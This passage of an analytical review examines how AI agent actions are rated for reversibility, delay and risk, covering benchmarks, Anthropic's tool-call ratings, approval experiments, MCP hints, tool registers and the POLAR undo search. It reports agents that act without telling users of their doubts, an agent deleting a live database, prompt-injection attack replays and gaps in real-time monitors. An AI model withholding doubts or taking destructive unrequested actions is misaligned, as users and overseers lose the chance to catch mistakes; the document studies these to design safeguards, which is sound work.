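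For reversibility, the researchers pooled their traces with those from the older collections. With their best prompts, Gemini and both versions of GPT-4 reached about 55%, while Apple's MM1.5 and Ferret-UI reached 65% and 67%. Step-by-step reasoning did not always help, and it lowered Gemini's score to 47%. The Apple models may have scored higher because they leaned towards "instantly reversible" rather than because they judged reversibility better, since about 85% of the pooled traces came from the older collections, where most tasks are easy to undo.

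The prompts may also have lowered the scores. The version printed in the paper lists four kinds of reversibility but omits the time limit, which appears only in a worked example about a message telling the user's boss that the user quit. Another example labels the screenshot "instantly reversible" and states that deleting it restores the initial state, but a few lines later the reasoning is that deleting it does not undo the exposure.

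Zhang and colleagues did not score the models on execution verification or impact scope because the recorded actions varied too little in these categories. Users could check nearly every action on the screen, and most actions had an immediate impact. The participants had been told to produce actions with an impact, so they probably passed over those with delayed effects. They also had no smart-home devices to connect to the phone, which ruled out cases like the garden watering.

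Even with a wider choice of actions, a delay rating would be hard to test with this method, because each recording stops soon after the action. An annotator could watch an agent switch off renewal for a web address but would not see the booking page at that address go offline six weeks later. The annotator would have to guess the delay, so a model's agreement with the label would not show that its rating was accurate. A proper test would require someone to follow up each action until its effect appeared or a fixed period ended.

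### Applying the labels to delayed effects

Earlier sections describe the kind of cases that the recordings lacked. The definitions in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy suggest the labels below for those cases, which the researchers did not rate themselves.

| Action | Reversibility | Execution verification | Impact scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off renewal for a web address | Multi-stage: free until the registration lapses, then a purchase | Easy | Future |
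| Paying the plumber twice by card | Multiple steps within a time limit | Easy | Immediate |
| Releasing a page that resets a customer setting | Multi-stage: repair needs a backup that expires | Easy | Enduring or subtle |
| Opening a folder to anyone with the link | Instantly reversible until someone opens the passport scans | Easy | Future |
| Emailing the salary list to a supplier | No label fits | Easy | Immediate, with more harm possible in the future |

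The reversibility ratings are fairly accurate, except for the salary list. Execution verification is "easy" in every row because each action ran as the agent requested. The user can confirm that the second $900 left the account, but that doesn't show the payment was a duplicate. The category would help detect a command that failed, such as the one to the watering system, but not a mistaken command that worked.

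Impact scope also gives little indication of when people would find out. The duplicate payment has an immediate impact, yet the household recognised it only on day 27. The web address and the open folder are both labelled "future", although one did harm after six weeks and the other after five months. A company that keeps backups for 30 days needs to know whether an effect is likely to show on day 4 or day 40, but it can't work that out from the label.

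### Later tests with current models

A search up to December 2026 found no study that repeated Zhang and colleagues' test with newer models. The closest is *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which tested how 20 models respond when one feature of a risky situation changes. The researchers took 157 records of agents at work and cut each one off just before a dangerous step. In one record, a user wants a computer to shut down at midnight, but video-editing software is still running. A variation replaces that software with an intensive-care monitor. The tested model then writes the agent's next thought and action, and a panel of other language models judges whether the action is safe.

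The variations cover six features, none of which is delay: the harm an action does directly, the number of people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect, and reversibility. For reversibility, they contrast a file that the user can restore with confidential information that has become public.

When the agent had no safe way to do what the user wanted, the leading models acted unsafely in 27–40% of cases, compared with 5–7% when a safe way existed. Without a safe way, general open-weight models acted unsafely in 58–83% of cases. Unsafe actions were particularly common after changes to the number of people affected or to prior review. Removing the review made 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe. Part of that rise may reflect how the judges defined safety, since an agent could take the same step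 both times and the judges might call it safe only while someone could still stop it. These scores measure whether agents act carefully rather than whether they can tell how reversible an action is, so they can't be compared with the 55–67% in the older test.

Making an action reversible can also change how an agent behaves. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes agents whose tools returned only part of the relevant information, so another record might also match the user's request. The experimenters repeated some tests on 13 agents, replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one. In one setting, four agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often. In another, 12 of the agents acted, and 11 of those told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs when they acted.

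An agent can sensibly take more chances with an action that people can undo. But if it doesn't mention its doubts, the user has less reason to check, and a mistake takes longer to notice while the time left to undo it runs out. The agent's report to its user can therefore matter as much as the class of the action, particularly when a mistake causes no visible trouble at first.

### Stakes, reversibility and access

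*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, uses reversibility to set how closely an agent should be watched. *Real-time failure detection* here means automated monitoring that flags unusual behavior as it happens and then stops the agent or alerts a person. The report's contributors included researchers from universities, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

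They argue that the need for such monitoring depends on three factors: the *stakes* (how serious a failure could be), *reversibility* (how easily someone could correct it), and *affordances* (what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions). Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, which is a good reason to concentrate it where a failure would be hardest to repair.

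The report's examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. Earlier sections showed that all three categories are too broad. Its examples of reversible actions include working through another company's interface "with conditional reversibility". The PocketOS agent deleted data with a single request to such an interface, so its action would appear on both lists.

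Leaving out delay matters more for a method that relies on noticing failures as they happen. A monitor can detect a tool call and anything that follows within seconds or minutes. A monitor could have stopped the PocketOS deletion if it had checked the request before sending it. It would probably have missed the reset grocery settings, which caused no errors. Real-time monitoring is most useful when the request looks wrong or the effect shows quickly. For slower effects, a company also needs someone to check again later, while the action can still be undone.

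The EU AI Act also has a reversibility criterion, though it applies to whole uses of AI rather than single actions. *Article 7* lists 11 criteria that the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the Act's list of high-risk ones. One is the extent to which the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights can never count as easily reversible. Those rights include the protection of personal data, so a leak of the tenants' passport details would not qualify even if the letting agency closed the link within seconds.

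None of the 11 criteria covers delay. One criterion may even favour uses whose harm appears late, because the Commission must consider whether reports or documented allegations show that a use has already caused harm. If a use takes three years to cause harm, there will be no harm to report in the first two. The Commission must also consider the potential extent of harm, which doesn't depend on past reports, but evidence of potential harm is easier to dispute. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses on this list to December 2027 and left these criteria unchanged.

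### Delay in units of time

The same search found no scheme that uses minutes, days or any other unit to score the delay before an action's effects show. Several recent schemes rate reversibility without delay, including the one by Waghmare and Sufi, which is covered in the section on registers of tools. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades actions by reversibility, whether they affect other people and whether they give anyone new access. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts the actions of screen-operating agents into reversible, compensable and irreversible ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) comes closer to using time, since one of its 12 classes includes trades "within a cancel window". However, the window is the time available to undo a trade, and its length does not affect the class.

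*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) has a category called "Delay", which covers the pause before an action runs. Its values include a fixed wait, like Gmail's 30-second hold, and a wait until another agent agrees. The time to observable effect starts only when this pause ends.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) sets a medium-term band of 1 to 10 years between temporary harm and harm that lasts for generations. These bands measure how long harm lasts, which Klinke and Renn call persistency. Similar bands for delay would be easy to define, for example "within an hour", "within a month" and "after more than a year", but it would be much harder to decide which band an action belongs in before its effects show.

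## A language model's ratings of a million tool calls

Zhang and colleagues tested language models on a few hundred recordings that people had already labelled. In February 2026, Anthropic published ratings that its own model, Claude, gave to 998,481 tool calls from customers' ordinary traffic. Privacy limits kept Anthropic's researchers from reading those calls, so the ratings are hard to check.

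### What Claude saw and scored

The researchers took a random sample of tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, made through the public API that other companies' software uses to reach Anthropic's models. They rated each call separately because Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same agent's session.

For each call, Claude could read the conversation up to that point and the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a company gives the model. This gave Claude much more to judge by than the tool's name. For example, the conversation might show that an email is going to 3,000 customers.

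Claude gave each call a risk score and an autonomy score, both from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be working independently. The researchers wrote no criteria for the numbers in between, relying on Claude's general judgment so that it could weigh factors they hadn't thought of. As a result, a score of 4 has no fixed meaning. Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare actions rather than to judge any single action.

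Claude also answered separate questions about each call, and could reply that the context was inconclusive. It classified 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, as irreversible. It found that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way.

The 73% is an upper bound because Claude's mistakes were mostly cases where it reported human involvement and there was none. When the researchers checked some classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved. It could be misled if, for example, a company used an agent to screen forum posts, because the conversation would be full of people's words but none of those people would be supervising the agent. The 80% may be too high for the same reason, since human approval counts as a safeguard.

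The bound applies only to human involvement that the context could reveal. If a company's staff review an agent's work the next morning, neither Claude nor Anthropic can see that review.

### Eight thousand irreversible calls

The study gives its precise definition of "irreversible" in an appendix, and the definition matters for a figure this small. If the study counted most customer emails as compensable, as Zhai and colleagues do, the figure would presumably fall.

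Even a small error rate can greatly change the count of irreversible calls, because there are more than a hundred reversible calls for every irreversible one. If Claude wrongly labeled 1 reversible call in 200 as irreversible, those errors would account for about 5,000 of the 8,000 irreversible labels. If it instead made no errors of that kind but missed half of the irreversible calls, the true number would be 16,000. Random errors don't cancel out in the count of a rare label, as they largely do in an average risk score.

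Rating the same call several times can reveal such errors. Cursor, the maker of the coding tool involved in the PocketOS deletion, did this with its automated reviewer of agent actions. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the developers usually concluded that the reviewer's instructions were too vague. This test doesn't detect mistakes that the reviewer makes every time.

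Even if the 0.8% is accurate, it is a share of calls and not of tasks. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task of 100 calls included at least one would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

The real share of such tasks is probably lower, because irreversible calls are concentrated in certain agents. Some agents write to customers all day, while others only edit files. But a company can't conclude from the 0.8% that its own agent will almost never do something permanent.

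The sample also leans towards software engineering, which made up nearly half of the calls. An agent that edits a file 200 times adds far more calls to a random sample than one that books a single trip. If none of the software calls were irreversible, about 1.6% of the other calls would be.

The figures would be more reassuring if humans had supervised the irreversible calls, but the published percentages don't show whether they did. About 270,000 calls had no visible human involvement, and that group could contain all 8,000 irreversible calls or none of them.

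### Bug fixes and cryptocurrency trades

The researchers grouped similar calls into clusters and published average scores for some clusters with high risk or high autonomy. The table shows four of these clusters. Its last two columns apply the distinctions from earlier sections and are not part of Anthropic's ratings.

| Kind of call | Risk | Autonomy | When a mistake could show | How far anyone could undo it |
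|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing patients' medical records to users who request them | 4.4 | 3.2 | At once in an access log; perhaps never to the patient | Not at all once the wrong person has read them |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 | Minutes for a crash; weeks or years for wrong data or a security flaw | The code exactly; the data only sometimes |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 | Minutes for a wrong order; longer for a bad strategy | By trading back at the current price, plus fees |
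| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 | When a fault that the check missed causes trouble | Nothing to undo |

The medical records example supports rating by model judgment. Retrieving a record doesn't change the database, so a scheme based on tool type would probably treat the call as harmless. Claude gave these calls one of the higher average scores in the published list, presumably because of who might read the records.

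The gap between the scores for bug fixes (3.6) and cryptocurrency trades (2.2) is harder to interpret. A live website may serve thousands of people, while many of the trades may have been small or simulated, and Anthropic can't tell whether any of them were carried out. The scores could therefore be a fair guide to the amount of harm at stake, but they don't show which precautions each action needs. A company that deploys bug fixes needs to keep the old version and the old data, and to keep checking for faults after the release. A company that lets an agent trade needs to limit the size of each order beforehand, because trading back after the price has moved locks in the loss.

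An average can also hide a few very risky calls. If 85% of the trades scored 1 because they were simulated, and 15% scored 9 because they risked somebody's savings, the average would be 2.2, about the same as if every trade scored 2. The study also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, to protect privacy, so a rare and dangerous kind of action might not appear.

Some of the calls rated riskiest were probably tests. Calls that hid code for stealing API keys inside what looked like ordinary development work had the highest average in the published list, 6.0. Anthropic believes many attempts to steal data in its sample were security tests. Deleting a test database may be as permanent as deleting a real one, but nobody loses anything by it.

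### What happened after the call

Claude didn't rate the delay before an effect would show. Such a rating would have been as hard to check here as with the phone recordings, because the conversation Claude saw ended at the tool call.

The ratings can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. Suppose an agent saves a customer list to a folder and later opens that folder to anyone with the link. Saving the list looks harmless when Claude rates it, because the second call hasn't happened yet. *Agentic Accountability* (2026) proposes setting human approval for each action by its stakes and reversibility, and adds a check for "tier laundering" across combined actions.

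The sample covers only agents that use Anthropic's models, and agents have changed since early 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, among tools developers download for use with MCP, the share of monthly downloads going to tools that act on other systems, rather than read or analyse, rose from 24% to 65% in about a year. Downloads don't measure how often tools are called, and many of these tools do nothing worse than edit a file, but the trend is a reason not to treat 0.8% as a constant.

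### Later ratings

A search up to December 2026 found no repeat of the million-call ratings and no equivalent from another company. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, but it examines how people direct coding work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses another company's data on Claude Code and measures how long sessions last.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes the closest thing to a successor. In auto mode, a language model checks the agent's tool calls and blocks the dangerous ones, so the user no longer has to approve each action. To compare this with manual approval, the researchers took sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

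Rating whole sessions avoids some of the problems of rating calls in isolation. The harm scale also includes descriptions of its levels, unlike the earlier risk score. A 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and a 0 is a "fully reversible" action confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.

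That last example is odd, because nobody can restore an overwritten file without a copy. The overwrite is harmless because nobody needs the old contents. The scale combines the severity of a harm with how far it can be undone, so it has no clear place for a small permanent harm or a large one that a backup can repair.

At level 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These percentages aren't comparable to the 0.8%, because they describe sessions that had already looked suspicious. Users also chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups of users could explain part of the gap.

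### Whether a person should approve every action

In its February study, Anthropic argues against rules that would make a person approve everything an agent does, because they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its evidence comes from Claude Code, where people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that they may also have been doing harder work that needed more correction.

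A later experiment is stronger evidence against constantly asking people for approval. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise, and partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

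Anthropic sells the product that did better in the experiment. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects, and people might be more careful with their own company's database. But actual users approve 97% of permission requests, so the testers' habit of clicking "yes" was not unique to the experiment.

People object more often when they review a whole plan. Claude Code can present one before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) recommends this kind of review for long tasks, where people tend to tune out repeated requests. Many of the rejections may be about taste rather than danger. A plan also can't list an action the agent thinks of later. For example, PocketOS's agent decided to delete a volume only when it ran into an unexpected login problem.

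Requiring approval is much easier to justify when it covers only irreversible actions. Watching an agent and stepping in works if the user can still stop the action or undo it. When the undo window is zero, a check is useful only before the call. Users would also have far fewer requests to read. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, an agent would request approval for one call in 125.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In a March reply to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it wrote that a pause "may be worth the friction" before an agent deletes a live database or messages a large mailing list (Anthropic, 2026). The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a law should require the pause or leave it to companies and their users. Anthropic warns that detailed rules could lock in one design while the technology is still changing. The argument for a law is that the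 person who switches off approvals is often not the one who gets hurt. The furniture maker's customers and the letting agency's tenants, for example, have no say in the agent's settings.

A legal rule would also need a dependable way to tell which actions are irreversible. Anthropic points out in its reply that an action's consequences often depend on context the model can't see. If Claude misses half of the irreversible calls, then under a rule that relies on its labels, those calls would run without anyone being asked. People who are asked may still approve a destructive command, as Grigorev did with the one that deleted his course database. Even the testers who had seen few earlier requests let most of the dangerous commands through. Rarer requests that spell out what would be lost might work better, but the experiment didn't test them.

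Mandatory approval, alongside an automated check, seems justified for actions that are both irreversible and serious. Requiring it for every appointment reminder would lead people back to clicking "yes" out of habit. Anthropic still advises users of auto mode to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Such a rule would still miss some of the worst cases in earlier sections. Switching off a web address's renewal and creating PocketOS's token were both easy to undo at first, so neither would have triggered a request for approval. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* comes closer to covering them, because its criteria include how quickly a change affects users as well as how easily someone can reverse it. But a slow effect can be more dangerous, as it was with the lapsed web address. To cover that case, the rule would have to require approval whenever an action's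 effect is likely to show too late to undo. A risk score from 1 to 10 doesn't contain the information needed to apply that rule.

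## Registers of tools and automatic searches for an undo path

A developer can write down beforehand what each tool does and how to undo it, so that ordinary code can look up the rating before a call runs instead of having a model judge every call. Many agents already receive simple labels of this kind through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a *server* is a program that offers tools and a *client* is the program that runs the agent and passes on its calls.

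### MCP's four hints

The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

- *Read-only*: the tool doesn't change its environment. The default is no.
- *Destructive*: the tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them. The default is yes.
- *Idempotent*: repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. The default is no.
- *Open-world*: the tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does. The default is yes.

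A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog suggests that a client could skip the confirmation for a tool marked read-only, warn the user before running one marked destructive, and retry one marked idempotent after a failure.

Each server describes its own tools, and nobody has to check the descriptions. According to the same post, a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The specification therefore bars clients from basing decisions on hints from servers they don't trust. Because the defaults already assume the worst case, a hint can only make a client less careful, and a hint from an untrusted server shouldn't have that effect. The hints are more useful when a company runs the server itself.

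Many servers don't provide these hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, picked 400 servers at random from those that people install on their own computers. Of these, 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no hints. Servers labelled either all of their tools or none. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step of their own, with a plausible range of 43% to 88%. In 39 of the 41 client programs they examined, a destructive hint did not affect whether the program asked the user to confirm.

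Even accurate hints are a poor guide to whether an action can be undone. The "destructive" hint distinguishes deleting from adding, but some of the worst actions only add something. Creating PocketOS's token removed nothing, so a server could have accurately labelled that tool non-destructive. By the same definition, deleting a file that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days is destructive, even though anyone can restore the file during that time.

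The hints are also set for each tool rather than each call, so a payment tool has the same hints whether it sends money by card or by wire. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists hints that vary by call as an open question, and a draft proposal would add checks before a call runs.

### Five classes, and rules that read the arguments

Waghmare and Sufi keep a separate register that records each tool's class and the reason for it. Each class comes with a suggested policy.

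| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The user can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time |
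| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

R3 is the main addition to Zhai and colleagues' four classes. It covers every change to access or credentials, however easy to undo, so an agent would have to ask before creating a token like PocketOS's. This is cruder than rating a token by the worst action it permits, but it doesn't require anyone to work out what that action is. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines recovery that needs a person with a separate, blanket rule about access.

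R1 is the hardest class to claim because it requires all three conditions from the section on emails: a full record of the earlier state, the power to restore it without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. An activity log might meet only the first condition. It can show that a setting used to be "never", but the user may not have permission to change it back, and a customer may already have received the wrong milk.

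A company can move some tools into R1 by saving a copy before each call. The classifier, the program that looks up a tool's class, then needs confirmation that the copy exists. If copying fails, the tool's original class applies. The company has to make the copy and check that it is complete, because the classifier does neither.

A tool's base class reflects the broadest thing it can do, and rules that read the call's arguments can lower it. Suppose a payment tool has the base class R4, because it can send wires, and two rules:

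1. If the call only asks for a preview, the class is R0.
2. If the route is "card", the class is R2.

The classifier applies the first rule that matches. A preview of a card payment is R0, and a real card payment is R2. A wire transfer matches neither rule, so it stays at R4. A call that leaves out the route also stays at R4, because missing information never lowers the class.

A rule like this is safe only if it describes a narrow kind of call known to be harmless. Checking that a dangerous word is missing isn't enough. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes the data. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of their rules, and all gave the expected class. However, they derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows the rules.

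### How far the register agrees with other ratings

The register covers 536 tools on 20 servers, with 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. The R4 tools, more than a fifth of the total, are irreversible. Claude labelled only 0.8% of Anthropic's million tool calls as irreversible. The shares differ because the second is a share of calls rather than tools, and agents read and edit files far more often than they send emails.

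To compare the register with MCP's hints, Waghmare and Sufi turned the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and all other open-world tools became R4. The remaining tools, which deal with no outside parties, became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination of hints produces R2, because no hint concerns compensation. A tool that books a refundable ticket would therefore be classed as R4.

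Comparable hints were available for 481 tools. The hints and the register disagreed on 118 of these, about a quarter, with the hints stricter for 85 and laxer for 33. The overall match rate makes the hints look better than they are, because 280 of the 363 matches were tools that both rate as read-only. Of the 178 tools that the register places above R0, the hints gave the same class for only 83.

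A client that asks for approval from R2 upwards would treat 61 tools differently depending on whether it used the hints or the register. With the hints, it would ask for approval for 41 tools that it would allow without asking under the register, and it would allow 20 that would need approval under the register. Ten tools rated irreversible in the register have a read-only hint. These differences don't show which rating is right, because the register is itself a draft that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance.

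Sufi, who co-wrote the paper, also reviewed 150 of the register's ratings. Of the 148 ratings Sufi gave, 75 matched the register. This 51% agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody established the correct class for each tool. An AI system proposed 139 of the 148 ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. At least one proposal was wrong, because it put a browser's search tool in R0 even though the tool has an option that writes the results to a file.

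The figure understates how often the reviewer would agree with the whole register, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, and the reviewer agreed much more often about R0. Weighting each class by its size in the register gives a match rate of about 74%.

The reviewer kept 28 of the 34 R0 ratings and 30 of the 34 R4 ratings, but only one of the 31 R1 ratings, and moved the other 30 R1 tools to a stricter class. Such differences arose partly over whether an outsider might have seen the change. R1 is the highest class in which an agent can make changes without asking, so a wrong R1 rating would be the most likely to let a mistake through.

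### Replaying 2,158 runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied the register's classes to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two benchmarks to see how the classes would work in practice. AgentDojo tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. τ²-bench simulates customer service. Of the 2,158 runs, 1,209 were ordinary tasks and 949 contained an injected attack.

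They compared two policies. The first is a simple read/write rule that requires approval before any call that changes something. The second uses the classes and adds a *session guard*. Once the agent has read any data, the guard rates every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This covers some of the combinations that rating calls one at a time misses, such as reading a customer list and then posting it elsewhere.

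The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of them the researchers could identify the action that carried it out. The session guard would have required approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the read/write rule. In the ordinary runs, the session guard would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the read/write rule.

All 11 extra cases depend on how the policy treats web page fetches. The guard counts a fetch as a possible leak because the address can carry data to the site's owner. When the researchers treated fetches as ordinary reads, the guard's score also fell to 18. A read/write rule that asked before fetching pages from unapproved sites would probably have done about as well, so the replay is better evidence for watching web requests than for having five classes.

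The classes also didn't reduce the number of interruptions, because hardly any of the recorded actions were R1 actions, which an agent can take without asking. Simulating a saved copy before suitable file changes removed one approval request from the 1,209 ordinary runs. A policy that asked only about severe actions cut the requests to 1,087, but it would have stopped only 9 of the 29 attacks.

Asking for approval also doesn't always prevent an attack. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command when asked. A replay can't show how a user would have answered, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

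### When restoring the old version erases someone's work

Suppose an agent wrongly changes a paragraph in a shared document on Monday, and a colleague rewrites a different paragraph on Tuesday. On Wednesday somebody notices the mistake and restores the copy saved before the agent's edit, which removes both the mistake and the colleague's work.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this case by trying three ways of undoing the edit on four small text files that differed in their characters and line endings.

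Restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's change every time. A more careful method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. It protected the colleague's work every time, but it left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix.

The third method was a *three-way merge*, which compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it, and the file as it is now. The difference between the first two versions is the agent's work, and the difference between the last two is the colleague's. The program can therefore remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's, and it did so in all four files. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the program could not separate the two edits and left the file for a person.

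This problem gets worse the longer an effect takes to show. A backup kept for 30 days is still available on day 25, but restoring it would erase more work each day because other people keep working. At the grocery company from the section on code deployments, restoring the whole database after one day would erase about 20,000 orders, and after 25 days it would erase half a million. The undo window shows only how long the backup will exist, so it needs a second figure for how much later work a restoration would erase.

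The same problem appeared in tests with Git and with SQLite, a small database program. The researchers ran six MCP tools in 16 situations, with two versions of each. Their test program issued the undo commands, so the tests show what the commands do rather than how well an agent would use them.

In Git, programmers save a set of changes as a *commit*. The register puts the tool for making a commit in R1, because a command to go back one commit reverses it. The command worked when no other commit had followed the agent's. When a colleague had added one, the command removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest one prevented this.

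The command also failed when the agent's commit completed a merge of two branches. Going back one commit restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. The R1 label for this tool is therefore correct only under conditions missing from the register.

In one case from the SQLite tests, an agent creates a table, a colleague adds a row to it, and somebody then undoes the agent's action by deleting the table. This also deletes the colleague's row, but the database now exactly matches its original state. A test that only compared the state before the action with the state after the undo would wrongly record a perfect recovery.

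Another SQLite tool changes existing rows, and the register puts it in R4. The tool commits its changes before it replies, so the database's rollback command can no longer undo them. In these tests, the researchers could still reverse this R4 action if they had saved the old value beforehand. Their undo command restored the row only if it still contained what the agent had written, and it kept later changes to other rows. A company would still have to be sure that nobody had acted on the wrong value.

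Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on the software around the tool. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from an editor with formatting. An agent that closes a tab may therefore lose a user's draft in one browser but be able to restore it in another.

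These small tests cover situations that the researchers chose because they expected trouble, so the results don't show how often undoing goes wrong. People's changes also arrived one at a time in the tests, whereas in a busy system a colleague may save a change while the restoration is running.

### POLAR's search for a way back

A register holds a class that somebody has already chosen. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that instead looks for a sequence of steps that would undo what the agent is about to do. It uses a hand-written file stating which tools undo which, together with the current contents of the database. It gives each step a score from 0 to 1, according to five tiers:

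- *T1*: another tool exactly reverses the step. The score is *w*, the confidence of the person who wrote the entry.
- *T2*: the step is reversible while a stated condition holds. The score is *w* if the condition holds now and 0 if it doesn't.
- *T3*: another tool compensates for the step at some loss, such as a fee. The score is *w* × (1 − loss).
- *T4*: the step uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use voucher. The score is 0.
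- *T5*: the effect leaves the system, as an email does. The score is 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If that score is below 0.80, or if the program finds no complete undo path, POLAR blocks the call and replaces the agent's message with a standard refusal.

Suppose an airline's AI agent is about to add a bag to a booking, move the passenger to a later flight and email a voucher. The weights and the condition in this example are invented, but the two scores above zero also occurred in the experiments.

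| Step | Tier | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a bag | T2, if the flight hasn't left | 0.99 × 1 | 0.99 |
| Move to a later flight | T3, with a fare difference | 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) | 0.855 |
| Email the voucher | T5 | None | 0 |

POLAR works backwards from the last step, because steps have to be undone in reverse order. The email has no way back, so the result is

min(0.99, 0.855, 0) = 0 < 0.80

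and POLAR blocks the sequence, naming the email as the reason. Without the email, the score is 0.855 and the other two steps can go ahead. If the flight has already left, the condition for the bag fails and the score drops to 0 again.

Scoring a sequence by its weakest step makes refusals easy to explain, but it ignores losses that add up. Ten flight changes at 0.855 each still score 0.855 together, even though undoing them all could mean paying ten fare differences. Multiplying the ten scores would give 0.21. POLAR adds up the losses only when choosing between undo paths, not when deciding whether to block an action.

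The 0.80 threshold is also a choice, and a score of 0.855 doesn't mean an 85.5% chance of recovery. In a separate check, Kang and colleagues looked at decisions for which the search had found at least one possible undo path. At 0.80, 37% of the airline decisions passed. At 0.85, 18% would have passed, and at 0.50, all of them.

POLAR uses the hand-written file to predict how an action could be undone. It doesn't carry out the undo steps or simulate the database as it would be after the action. If the file omits an irreversible effect but lists a way to reverse another effect, POLAR can approve a call it should block. It also ignores what colleagues might do between the action and the undo, which was the main source of trouble in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

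### What POLAR's scores measure

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on six models in τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. They attempted 150 runs for each combination, with and without POLAR, and compared the average *reward*, the benchmark's score for completing a task correctly.

Reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. The largest gains were in airline tasks, where the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models' rewards fell by 0.07 and 0.12 in airline tasks, and by more than 0.2 each in retail. Some of these differences could be due to chance. When the researchers compared matching runs of the same task, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in eight combinations, four gains and four losses. Even the strongest of the six models, Qwen3.5-27B, is fairly small, so the results are not encouraging for using POLAR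 with leading models.

A higher reward doesn't show that POLAR prevented harm. The benchmark checks whether the agent did the task correctly, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless. If a weak agent often makes wrong changes, blocking most changes can raise its score even if POLAR can't tell which ones are reversible.

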